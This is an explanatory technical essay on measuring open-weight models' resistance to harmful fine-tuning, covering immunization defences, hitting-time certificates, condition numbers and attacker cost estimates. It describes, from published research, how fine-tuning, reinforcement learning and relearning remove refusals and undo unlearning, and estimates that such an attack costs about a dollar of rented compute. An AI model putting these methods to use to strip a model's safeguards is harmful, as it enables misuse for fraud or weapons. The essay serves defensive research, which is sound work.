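# Measuring a model's resistance to fine-tuning by the attacker's compute, data and training steps

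## Why open weights can be made costly to retrain but not impossible

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. A large language model consists of billions of weights and a description of how to combine them. Academics use open weights for research they couldn't do on a closed model, and companies adapt them to their own work. But someone can also retrain an open-weight model to help with fraud or weapons, so developers have looked for ways to change the weights before release so that such retraining works poorly.

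According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical defence can only aim to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The safety question is then how much compute, data and training an attacker would need, and how to measure this.

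### How training changes a model

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a language model it is usually the average error in predicting the next word of a text, which is low when the model gave high probability to the word that really came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small changes to the weights. The computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

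$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ updates, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far each update goes. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but if it is too high the updates overshoot and can ruin the model. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so in practice each update uses a batch, a small sample of the examples. Each update is called an optimization step. A run of 1,000 steps with 32 examples per batch processes 32,000 examples, counting repeats.

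Pretraining starts from random weights and runs through trillions of words. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from the pretrained weights, with a far smaller dataset. It takes far fewer resources because the weights already hold most of what the model needs to learn. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources further by leaving each original weight matrix fixed and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 LoRA for it trains only about 131,000, less than one percent. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that such techniques had made even the largest models adaptable on commodity hardware, in arguing that export controls on chips would not stop small-scale adaptation.

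### Removing refusals and teaching new knowledge

One kind of harmful fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. A chat model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may still contain the explanation, because safety training mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little further training on a relevant task revives them. Removing refusals means removing this wrapper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an attack that did so with ten adversarially designed examples and less than $0.20 of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

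Teaching a model something it never learned takes more work than removing its refusals, because the attacker has to find or write the material and the training has to build a capability instead of uncovering one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did both to OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. To remove refusals, they added a stage of reinforcement learning, which uses a reward score instead of a fixed target text, and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% and scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, held up.

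To raise the model's ability in biology, Wallace and colleagues trained it to use a web browser, gathered public and in-house biology datasets, and built a synthetic dataset of laboratory protocols with planted errors for the model to find. Scores rose on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, and it beat OpenAI's o3 model on only one of the internal biology evaluations, by one point. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

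A measurement of the compute, data or training steps needed for one of these jobs therefore does not apply to the other. Relearning attacks, which restore knowledge that a developer tried to delete after pretraining (a technique called unlearning), fall between the two. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone state-of-the-art unlearning. Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining altogether seems to last longer, but a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them, with no further training, if its prompt included the relevant textbook or paper.

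Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, so a model that produces harmful text but has lost its fluency does not qualify. A defender can therefore succeed either by keeping the model harmless under attack or by ensuring that the attack destroys its general capability.

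### The defender moves first

A content filter is separate from a model's weights, so people who download the model can remove it. Henderson and colleagues note that users of an open image generator could remove its filter by deleting a few lines of code. That leaves the safeguards built into the weights, which the developer cannot fix in copies already downloaded. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. It cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, also says that release is irreversible.

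Fine-tuning attacks can also work on closed models. The ten-example attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this to argue that restricting weights misses the underlying vulnerability. The argument is partly right, but a company that runs the fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, and it can do none of this once it has published the weights.

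Zloczower and colleagues describe the result as an asymmetry. The defender commits to a fixed set of weights, and the attacker then studies them and chooses the data, objective, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), learning rate and number of steps. The defender could also have trained for longer, but only before release, and the attacker picks a budget afterwards.

Immunization means preparing a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning goes slowly, usually by optimizing it against a simulated attacker. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) shows an image generator, immunized against learning Van Gogh's style, that resisted the simulated attacker but not a different one. Modest changes can defeat such a defence, such as using other training images or fine-tuning settings, or editing the weights before training starts.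 In some cases the immunized model relearned the blocked capability at least as quickly as the untreated one.

A developer who releases open weights commits to a defence before any attacker begins, as does someone who publishes an encrypted file. Good encryption still holds because the publisher keeps the key, but the developer keeps nothing back. Anyone who can run the model can compute its outputs, and therefore its loss on any data and the gradient of that loss. If some setting of the weights would make the network both capable and harmful, that setting exists whatever weights the developer published, and the attacker can change any of them to get closer to it. A defence can make that setting harder to reach from the published weights, but cannot eliminate it.

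Henderson and colleagues concede that their own method doesn't make retraining impossible, because an attacker stuck at a bad starting point could reset parts of the network, or even most of it. But each reset discards some of the expensive pretraining, and the defender is counting on that loss.

### The ceiling on any defence

Carried to its end, resetting the network is training from scratch, and no defence can cost an attacker more than that. There are two other ways to do without the defended weights, and together they set a ceiling. Write $C$ for the cost of obtaining a harmful model of some stated ability:

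$$C_{\text{attacker}} = \min\{\,C_{\text{defended}},\; C_{\text{scratch}},\; C_{\text{distill}},\; C_{\text{other}}\,\}$$

Hardening the weights against fine-tuning is meant to raise only $C_{\text{defended}}$, the cost of fine-tuning the protected release. The other terms are the costs of pretraining a new model, distilling the released model into a new network, and fine-tuning an unprotected model of similar ability. Once $C_{\text{defended}}$ exceeds the lowest of these, a rational attacker would switch to that alternative, and further hardening would not raise the attacker's cost.

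Training from scratch requires pretraining-scale compute, a pretraining dataset and people who know how to use both. Very few organizations have all three for a frontier model, so if this were the only limit on a model's resistance to fine-tuning, the limit would be high.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts from its own weights, so a defence that depends on how the teacher's weights respond to training may not transfer. Refusals may transfer, but the attacker can then remove them from the student by ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker needs enough compute to generate the teacher's outputs and train on them, and a student large enough to learn the capabilities the attacker wants. Distillation can't give the student knowledge that the teacher lacks.

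*DistillGuard* (2026) suggests that it is hard to prevent distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. It tested nine configurations of defences on three benchmarks each, and in 26 of the 27 combinations the student kept between 93% and 103% of the score it reached with no defence. The exception was removing the teacher's written reasoning, which cut the student's score on a mathematics test to 46% of that baseline. Someone who has the teacher's weights can avoid this defence by generating the outputs themselves with the reasoning left in. The teacher and student came from the same model family, and the student was an already trained model of 7 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to distil a frontier model into an untrained network.

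An attacker can get around a model's defences by fine-tuning an unprotected model instead. Henderson and colleagues noted early on that malicious actors can do this if even one equally capable model is openly available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 in their assessment, and found that on most biology evaluations some existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released version. When a model has such a competitor, the most compute, data and training steps that any defence can force an attacker to use is roughly what an ordinary fine-tuning run on the competitor's weights requires. That limit also drops whenever someone publishes a stronger model without protection. A defence is therefore most useful while the model it protects is well ahead of the other available models.

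Most papers in this field leave out attackers who can pretrain a model, and several leave out those who can distil one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, since an attacker who did could instead train a model without safeguards. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) makes the same argument about attackers with the resources to train or heavily repurpose a separate model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, exclude both pretraining and distillation. Wallace and colleagues give their attacker a budget in the millions of dollars but assume that the attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

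Excluding pretraining is hard to fault, because nothing a developer does to released weights changes the cost of training a model without them. Excluding distillation is harder to justify, because the attack depends on the released model and an attacker with a budget in the millions might make substantial progress. Fine-tuning an unprotected competing model is also hard to exclude. No assumption about the attacker's budget rules it out, since anyone who can afford to attack the defended model can usually afford to fine-tune another.

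### How cost became the aim

*Self-Destructing Models* set the goal that most later work inherited. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that stays useful for desired tasks but is so costly to adapt to a harmful one that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They split the cost in two. If the attacker has little data, the defender tries to make the model learn no more from $n$ examples than a randomly initialized network would. If data is plentiful, even a random network will learn the task eventually, and what the pretrained model offers is a saving in compute:

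$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

$C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$ is the compute needed to reach performance $p$ from weights $\theta$ using the adaptation procedures in the set $\mathcal{F}$, and $\theta^{r}$ is a random starting point. The defender wants the compute saved by starting from the released weights instead of $\theta^{r}$ to be zero or less on the harmful task. At zero, attacking the release takes as much compute as training from scratch, which is the pretraining term of the ceiling. Henderson and colleagues tested only data requirements, on a very small language model and a single blocked task (guessing a person's gender from a biography), and left compute requirements to later work.

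Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, replaced the comparison with a random network by a comparison with the attacker's budget, counted in optimization steps. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a maximum acceptable level $\phi$. Write $M^{*}_{\theta[t]}$ for the immunized model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Strong resistance requires

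$$f(M^{*}_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for all } t,$$

so that no number of steps suffices. Weak resistance lets the model cross the threshold eventually, but only after at least a stated number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond what the attacker can pay for. (The number of steps an attack needs is now known as its hitting time, and a proved lower bound on it for a whole set of attacks is a certificate.) The paper is slightly loose here. It describes strong resistance as protection against an unlimited budget, but its formula ranges over the steps in $T$, a symbol it has already used for the attacker's compute budget. Read literally, the formula asks only that the model hold out until the budget is gone, which is weak resistance with a large number.

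Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a developer could make a model very resistant to fine-tuning just by overwriting its weights with noise. An immunized model must therefore also be stable, meaning that before any attack it performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did.

Generalization is required because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A model immunized on some harmful examples should also resist training on others from the same domain, such as questions about animal abuse when the defender left that category out. Resistance across domains, for example from toxic text to harmful question answering, is harder to achieve, and the paper leaves open how much of it to expect.

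Trainability is the condition that the immunized model can still learn harmless tasks in about the same number of steps as the original. It is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. The paper recommends it anyway because people with harmless purposes will try to remove a defence that blocks ordinary fine-tuning.

These conditions conflict in practice. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes a method called BECON, reports a clear trade-off between stronger resistance to harmful fine-tuning and overall performance. It also says BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than prevents it, so the method counts as weak resistance.

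### Whether strong resistance is attainable

No open-weight model can resist every possible attack, because an attacker with no limit on training steps can replace the weights with random numbers and pretrain. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes this case by assuming that attackers cannot train from scratch. Its framework covers supervised fine-tuning and sets aside reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. Strong resistance is then possible, but only against the attacks the framework covers.

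*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show that resistance to gradient descent may offer little protection. The model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by $ab$. The attacker wants $ab = 1$. If the developer releases the model with $a = b = 0$, the gradient is exactly zero and plain gradient descent never changes the weights, which technically counts as strong resistance. But an attacker who changes $b$ to 1 by hand can then reach the goal in a single gradient step of size 1.

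A developer could try to prevent harmful retraining by finding a point where the harmful loss is high and gradient descent cannot escape. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reviews theoretical work suggesting that such points are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find. An attacker can also escape them by adding random noise to the updates.

The 2024 paper suggests using cryptography for strong resistance, locking the weights so that nobody can modify them without authorization. One of its examples is *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which encrypts every parameter with keys derived from a secret master key. The network works properly only with the right key, and the encrypted weights withstand fine-tuning. But an open-weight release is meant for everyone to use, so the developer would have to give every user the key, and any user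 could then decrypt the weights and train them.

The defender would need a model that people can run on their own machines but cannot practically modify. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes releasing such a model as one way to ease the problem, but calls strictly preventing unauthorized changes to capable open-weight models an unsolved engineering problem. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) offers a partial solution. Key holders can fine-tune the model as usual, but accuracy falls to near-random without the key, so nobody else can usefully run it. The paper also leaves large language models to future work. *Gradient Immunity* keeps most weights open and protects a small safety-critical subset, for example by encryption. It assumes the attacker can update only the exposed weights, so its protection is no stronger than the method used to keep the attacker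 away from the rest.

Special hardware could prevent retraining by running the model only on chips that keep the weights hidden. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, could do the same, but Casper and colleagues report that existing frameworks can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in a language model. They do not count either arrangement as a traditional open-weight release, because users cannot independently run the full model. Weights that anyone can run and edit can therefore have only weak resistance to retraining.

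## How the attacker's cost is defined and counted

A claim of weak resistance is about a number of optimization steps. Checking it requires defining when an attack counts as successful and which attacks the claim covers. Rosati and colleagues define both in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, starting with a single attack.

### The hitting time of one attack

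An attack protocol, written $\mathcal{A}$, is a complete recipe for fine-tuning: which weights to train, with which optimizer and learning rate, and how to draw the batches. The attacker applies it to a dataset $D$ of harmful examples and succeeds when the loss on that dataset falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. The hitting time is the number of steps this takes from the released weights $\theta$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{D}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

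The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the attack's randomness, such as the order of the examples. If the average loss never reaches the threshold, the hitting time is infinite. The released model's loss must start above the threshold, so every successful attack takes at least one step.

One of the paper's examples is small enough to solve by hand. The model is a single weight $\theta$, the attacker wants it to equal a target $y$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the target by $1-\eta$, and so multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta)^2$. If the loss starts at $\mathcal{L}_0$, the hitting time is

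$$\tau^{\epsilon} = \left\lceil \frac{\log(\mathcal{L}_0/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\eta)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At a learning rate of 0.1, cutting the loss to a hundredth of its starting value takes 22 steps. At 0.5 it takes four.

Because the definition uses the average loss across runs, it can overstate how many steps an attacker needs. Suppose half of all runs bring the loss to zero by step 100 and the other half never reduce it. The average loss then stays at half its starting value, so the hitting time for any lower threshold is infinite, yet an attacker who tries twice has a 75% chance of success. The number of steps needed for a stated probability of success would be a better measure for this attacker.

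Loss is also only a stand-in for harm. In some experiments, Rosati and colleagues use accuracy on a set of questions instead. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses a harmfulness score and suggests two thresholds. The strict one is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. Under the lenient one, the defended model only has to be less harmful after an attack than an undefended model after the same attack. The paper doesn't regard meeting the lenient threshold as a real defence, but keeps it as a research goal for difficult datasets.

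### The cheapest attack in a family

Someone who holds the weights can choose among protocols, so what matters is the hitting time of the best one available. Rosati and colleagues write $\mathfrak{A}$ for an attack family, the set of attacks a claim covers, and take the minimum over it. A certificate is a lower bound $B$ on that minimum, calculated from some property $s(\theta)$ of the released model:

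$$B(s(\theta)) \;\le\; \tau_{\mathfrak{A}}^{\epsilon}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

The property could be how sharply the loss curves around the released weights, or how much information about the harmful data the weights contain. The bound has to hold for every model and attack dataset in a stated class, and for every attack in the family.

A certificate is more useful when it covers a larger family of attacks. In the one-weight example, the minimum is 22 steps if the family contains only learning rates up to 0.1, four if it goes up to 0.5, and one if it includes a learning rate of 1. A proof of the 22-step bound therefore doesn't cover an attacker who uses a learning rate above 0.1. Adding attacks to a family can lower the minimum but never raise it, which is why bounds are easier to prove for narrow families.

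*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends measuring an attack's strength by its learning rate and number of examples, and varying the learning rate from a value too low to teach the model anything up to one high enough to ruin it. Batch size and optimizer also matter, but the paper describes them as harder to specify. It also recommends using Newton's method to test any guarantee that assumes gradient methods. Newton's method corrects each step for the curvature of the loss, and it solves the one-weight example in a single step.

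An attacker can also change the weights before training begins. Rosati and colleagues allow this preprocessing in a family but start counting steps after it, so an edit that makes one pass over the weights adds nothing to the hitting time. They note that a certificate about compute would have to state the compute used for preprocessing separately. Otherwise, if an attacker did compute-intensive preprocessing and then a short fine-tuning run, the step count would understate the compute used in the whole attack.

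A complete claim therefore has several parts, as in this invented example: no attack that uses the AdamW optimizer at a learning rate of up to $10^{-4}$, on any 10,000 examples from a stated biology collection, brings the model to 60% on WMDP-Bio in under 5,000 steps while lowering its general-knowledge score by less than two points. (WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons.) The 60% threshold defines when the attack has succeeded, and changing it changes the number of steps needed. In the one-weight example, for instance, cutting the loss to a ten-thousandth takes 44 steps instead of 22. If the claim didn't specify the optimizer and learning rates, a single faster attack with any other settings would refute it. The data matters because examples close to the test questions would probably raise the score sooner than general biology text.

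An attack that ruins the model's general capability doesn't count as a success, so its step count can't be used to estimate the minimum a successful attack needs. By contrast, a certificate that ignores general knowledge still holds for attackers who want to preserve it, because they have fewer successful attacks to choose from, though the certified minimum may be lower than it could have been.

### What attacks and proofs can establish

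A successful attack puts an upper bound on the minimum cost. Suppose someone fine-tunes a defended model past the threshold in 500 steps, with its general capability intact. The minimum number of steps for any family of attacks that includes this one is then at most 500, and no later experiment can raise that bound.

Suppose an attack hasn't reached the threshold after 10,000 steps. This shows only that one protocol, on one dataset, takes more than 10,000 steps. A different learning rate might have succeeded in 50. Failed attacks, even a thousand of them, therefore put no upper or lower bound on the minimum number of steps, unless the family of attacks is small enough to test completely. If three learning rates all fail with everything else fixed, the result covers only those three runs.

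If skilled people try many methods and fail, an attack that needs little compute, data or training is less likely to exist. How much less likely depends on how well they searched, and there is no accepted way to convert the quality of a search into a number of training steps.

A lower bound needs a proof. Not every proof about training speed gives one, though. Suppose the loss can fall to zero, and that each step removes at least a fraction $a$ and at most a fraction $b$ of whatever loss remains. Then, apart from rounding,

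$$\frac{\log(\mathcal{L}_0/\epsilon)}{-\log(1-b)} \;\le\; \tau^{\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\log(\mathcal{L}_0/\epsilon)}{-\log(1-a)}$$

The hitting time has an upper bound because $a$ guarantees that the attacker makes progress, and a lower bound because $b$ limits that progress. For example, if no step could remove more than 0.1% of the current loss, the attacker would need at least 4,603 steps to reduce the loss to a hundredth of its initial value.

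Most textbook results on gradient descent use $a$, since people usually want to know that training will work. Rosati and colleagues prove one such result and point out that it is an upper bound on attack time, not a certificate. A certificate needs a limit like $b$ that holds at every set of weights the attack might pass through. Such a limit is difficult to establish for a deep network because the gradients and curvature change as the weights move, so a limit measured at release may no longer apply a hundred steps later.

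### Steps, examples and tokens

Even a correct bound on training steps does not determine what resources the attacker needs, and there is no agreed unit for measuring them. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the measures in use, and say this variety is one of the obstacles to evaluating defences.

To compare their attacks with earlier ones, O'Brien and colleagues collected every study they knew of that fine-tuned open-weight language models of over a billion parameters as an attack. For each attack, they recorded the number of distinct examples, the number of steps, and the steps multiplied by the batch size. They call the comparison rough because the models, data, text lengths and training settings all differed. The figures also cover each whole run, and some runs continued well after the attack had worked, so they don't show how much training the attack needed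 to first succeed (its hitting time).

Step count is an unreliable measure of an attack's cost because the attacker chooses how many examples each step processes. For example, the attack that Zloczower and colleagues used against six defences ran for 3,375 steps with eight examples per batch, so the model processed 27,000 examples. With 80 per batch, it would process the same number in 338 steps. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which often permits a higher learning rate, though ten times the batch rarely gives ten times the progress per step. Many proofs assume that each step uses the entire dataset. This attack's dataset has 9,000 examples, so one such step would take as much computation as 1,125 steps with a batch of eight.

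The 27,000 examples are 9,000 distinct examples, each used three times. The attacker has to find or write only the 9,000, but the computer has to process all 27,000. An attacker with little data and plenty of hardware can train on the same examples repeatedly, although at some point the model only memorizes them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck obtaining data is. It probably isn't one for removing refusals, because large collections of harmful questions and answers are already public.

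Counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, accounts for differences in the length of training examples. But different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and researchers don't all count the same ones. Zloczower and colleagues plot only the tokens of the harmful responses, because the loss depends on those alone, but the computer also processes the prompts. They warn that their counts measure how much training the model received and do not estimate compute. A token also takes about ten times as much arithmetic in a model with ten times the parameters.

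### Operations and money

Counting arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications) makes it possible to compare attacks on models of different sizes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks that search for harmful prompts instead of changing the weights, argues for this unit. The same attack can take far longer on one chip than another, or with less efficient software, but the number of operations stays the same. A single total can also include work as different as computing gradients, running a second model that proposes prompts, and running a third that judges the answers.

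For training there is a standard estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ now stands for the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about four, with two to carry the error back through the layers and two to work out how each weight should change. The estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is small for short texts.

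Suppose the attack above targets a model with 8 billion parameters and each example is 500 tokens long. Zloczower and colleagues cut examples off at 512, so this is on the high side. Then 27,000 examples come to 13.5 million tokens, and

$$C \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.35 \times 10^{7}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{17}$$

An accelerator (a chip built for AI work) that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in 27 minutes. That speed is about 40% of the Nvidia H100's advertised maximum, which is reasonable for well-written training code.

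An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the attack costs $1.33. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. At either of those prices, the attack costs between one and two dollars.

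| | Steps | Operations | H100-hours | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example attack | 3,375 | 6.5 × 10^17 | 0.45 | $1.33 |
| Ten times the steps | 33,750 | 6.5 × 10^18 | 4.5 | $13 |
| A thousand times the steps | 3,375,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 450 | $1,330 |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | | 7.2 × 10^23 | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

A defence that forced the attacker to take ten times as many steps would be a strong result by the field's standards, but it would add only about $12 to the cost of the attack. Casper and colleagues likewise say that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A thousandfold increase in steps would deter a casual user, but not a criminal group with a few thousand dollars. The attack would then take nearly three weeks on one H100, or a little over two days on eight.

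Zloczower and colleagues cite a remark from earlier work on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The table suggests that, similarly, few can fine-tune a model of this size for 3,000 steps but not 30,000.

Pretraining the same model takes about 1.1 million times as many operations as the attack. If the attacker has no similar unprotected model to use instead, pretraining sets the upper limit on how much compute any defence could force the attacker to use. A thousandfold increase in the attack's steps reaches less than a thousandth of that limit. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that distilling a comparable model takes compute of the same order of magnitude as pretraining it. If they are right, the limit would not be much lower for an attacker who can use distillation.

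Fine-tuning with LoRA costs somewhat less than the figures in the table. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the computer can skip most of the work of calculating how each one should change, which accounts for about two of the six operations. The example attack used LoRA, so it would take about 18 minutes and cost about 90 cents.

### Memory, and steps that cost more

The estimate of $1.33 assumes the job fits on the rented hardware. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with an optimizer such as AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The attacker would have to rent at least two H100s or use a technique that saves memory. LoRA needs much less memory because the optimizer stores state only for the small added matrices.

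A defender can make each fine-tuning step need more memory. When a model answers a question, the computer can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but in training it has to keep them for the backward pass. Sakamoto and colleagues replace certain blocks of the network with much deeper stacks of thin layers. The stacks have about the same total number of parameters as the blocks and are trained to give nearly the same outputs. Running the model takes little extra memory, but fine-tuning it takes more, in proportion to the added depth.

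The altered model has about as many parameters as the original, so $6ND$ gives almost the same compute estimate for both. The number of training steps can also stay the same. But fewer examples fit in memory at once, so the hardware works less efficiently and the attacker pays for more hours. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the GPU-hours needed for ordinary fine-tuning rise at least in proportion to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $r$ is the width of the thin layers. The proof assumes that the altered model needs as many tokens as the original, that speed depends on how many examples fit in memory, and that these blocks take up most of the memory. It doesn't cover attackers who use a method that stores fewer intermediate results.

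For this reason they define cost in GPU-hours, which they describe as "what the attacker actually pays". They set their target as a ratio instead of a number of steps. A defence has a locking factor of $\kappa$ if reaching a given level of performance costs at least $\kappa$ times as much from the defended model as from the original. A ratio is useful for comparing defences on different models, but a large ratio can still mean a small sum. If the original attack costs $1.33, a locking factor of 20 raises that to about $27.

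### Search and skill

The minimum over an attack family is the hitting time of its best protocol, which assumes the attacker picks that protocol on the first try. Most attackers don't know the best learning rate in advance. Sakamoto and colleagues also count the search, so if an attacker tries several batch sizes or learning rates before one works, every trial is added to the cost.

Leaving the search for settings out of the count doesn't affect whether a certificate is valid, since an attacker who has to search uses at least as many resources as one who doesn't. But it does matter for a reported attack. Someone who runs 40 configurations and publishes the step count of the best has shown what the attack requires of a person who already knows the settings. Finding those settings took 40 runs, or about $53 and 18 hours on one H100 for runs the size of the example.

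Searches can also take far fewer steps than that. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against fine-tuning attacks, includes a 40-trial search for the strongest version of a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps. The 40 trials total at most 2,560 steps, fewer than one run of the example attack. The search used the undefended model, and the researchers then searched again on the defended ones. An attacker could likewise test settings in short runs and then do a single long run, though settings that do well over 64 steps may not be the best over thousands.

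Skill is the hardest part of the attacker's cost to quantify. The attacker has to get training code running, notice when a run has damaged the model, and judge whether the answers to harmful questions are correct, which in biology may take an expert. Some attacks need hardly any computation, but the attacker has to know about them. For example, rescaling a few weight matrices before training takes one pass over the weights and no data, but few people would think of it unprompted.

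Sakamoto and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of skill out of their definition. They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and lacks only the private information used to build it, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. That seems right for open weights, because the first person to break a defence may need months and a good knowledge of optimization, but can then publish a script or the retrained model. Everyone after that needs only the computer time to run the script, or a download of the model.

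## What condition-number proofs establish

A certificate needs a limit on how quickly training can lower the harmful loss. One way to seek such a limit is to reshape the loss before release so that gradient descent on harmful data makes slow progress. The condition number describes the relevant part of that shape, and some work on immunization treats a large condition number as evidence that an attack will be slow.

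### Curvature and slow directions

In the one-weight example above, the loss was $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ and each step multiplied the distance to the target by $1-\eta$. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}h(\theta - y)^2$ instead, each step multiplies that distance by $1-\eta h$. Here $h$ is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves. When $h$ is small, the gradient is small, so each step covers little of the remaining distance.

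A model with many weights has a second derivative for every pair of them, and the Hessian is the matrix of all these. If the loss is quadratic, one can choose axes that make the Hessian diagonal. Each axis then behaves like a separate one-weight problem with its own curvature $h_i$, and the distance $e_i$ from the minimum along that axis changes as

$$e_{i,t} = (1 - \eta h_i)^t \, e_{i,0}$$

All the axes share one learning rate. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/h_{\max}$, the factor for the steepest axis falls below $-1$ and the weights overshoot by more at every step. The steepest axis therefore limits the learning rate, and progress along the flattest axis suffers for it. At $\eta = 1/h_{\max}$, each step multiplies the distance along the flattest axis by $1 - 1/\kappa$, where

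$$\kappa = \frac{h_{\max}}{h_{\min}}$$

is the condition number. (For a matrix in general, $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. The singular values of this Hessian are its curvatures.) Shrinking the distance along the flattest axis tenfold takes about $2.3\kappa$ steps, which is 230 steps for a condition number of 100. A defender would therefore like $\kappa$ to be large for harmful training data and small for harmless data.

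### An immunized linear model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this wish into a definition. Their attacker uses linear probing, which means keeping the released network fixed and training only a linear layer on top of its outputs. For the analysis, the released network is linear too. It is a square matrix $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into the features $x^\top\theta$. The attacker stacks the harmful inputs into a matrix $X_H$, with targets $Y$, and uses gradient descent to find the layer $w$ that minimizes

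$$\lVert X_H\theta w - Y \rVert^2$$

Up to a constant factor, the Hessian of this loss is

$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

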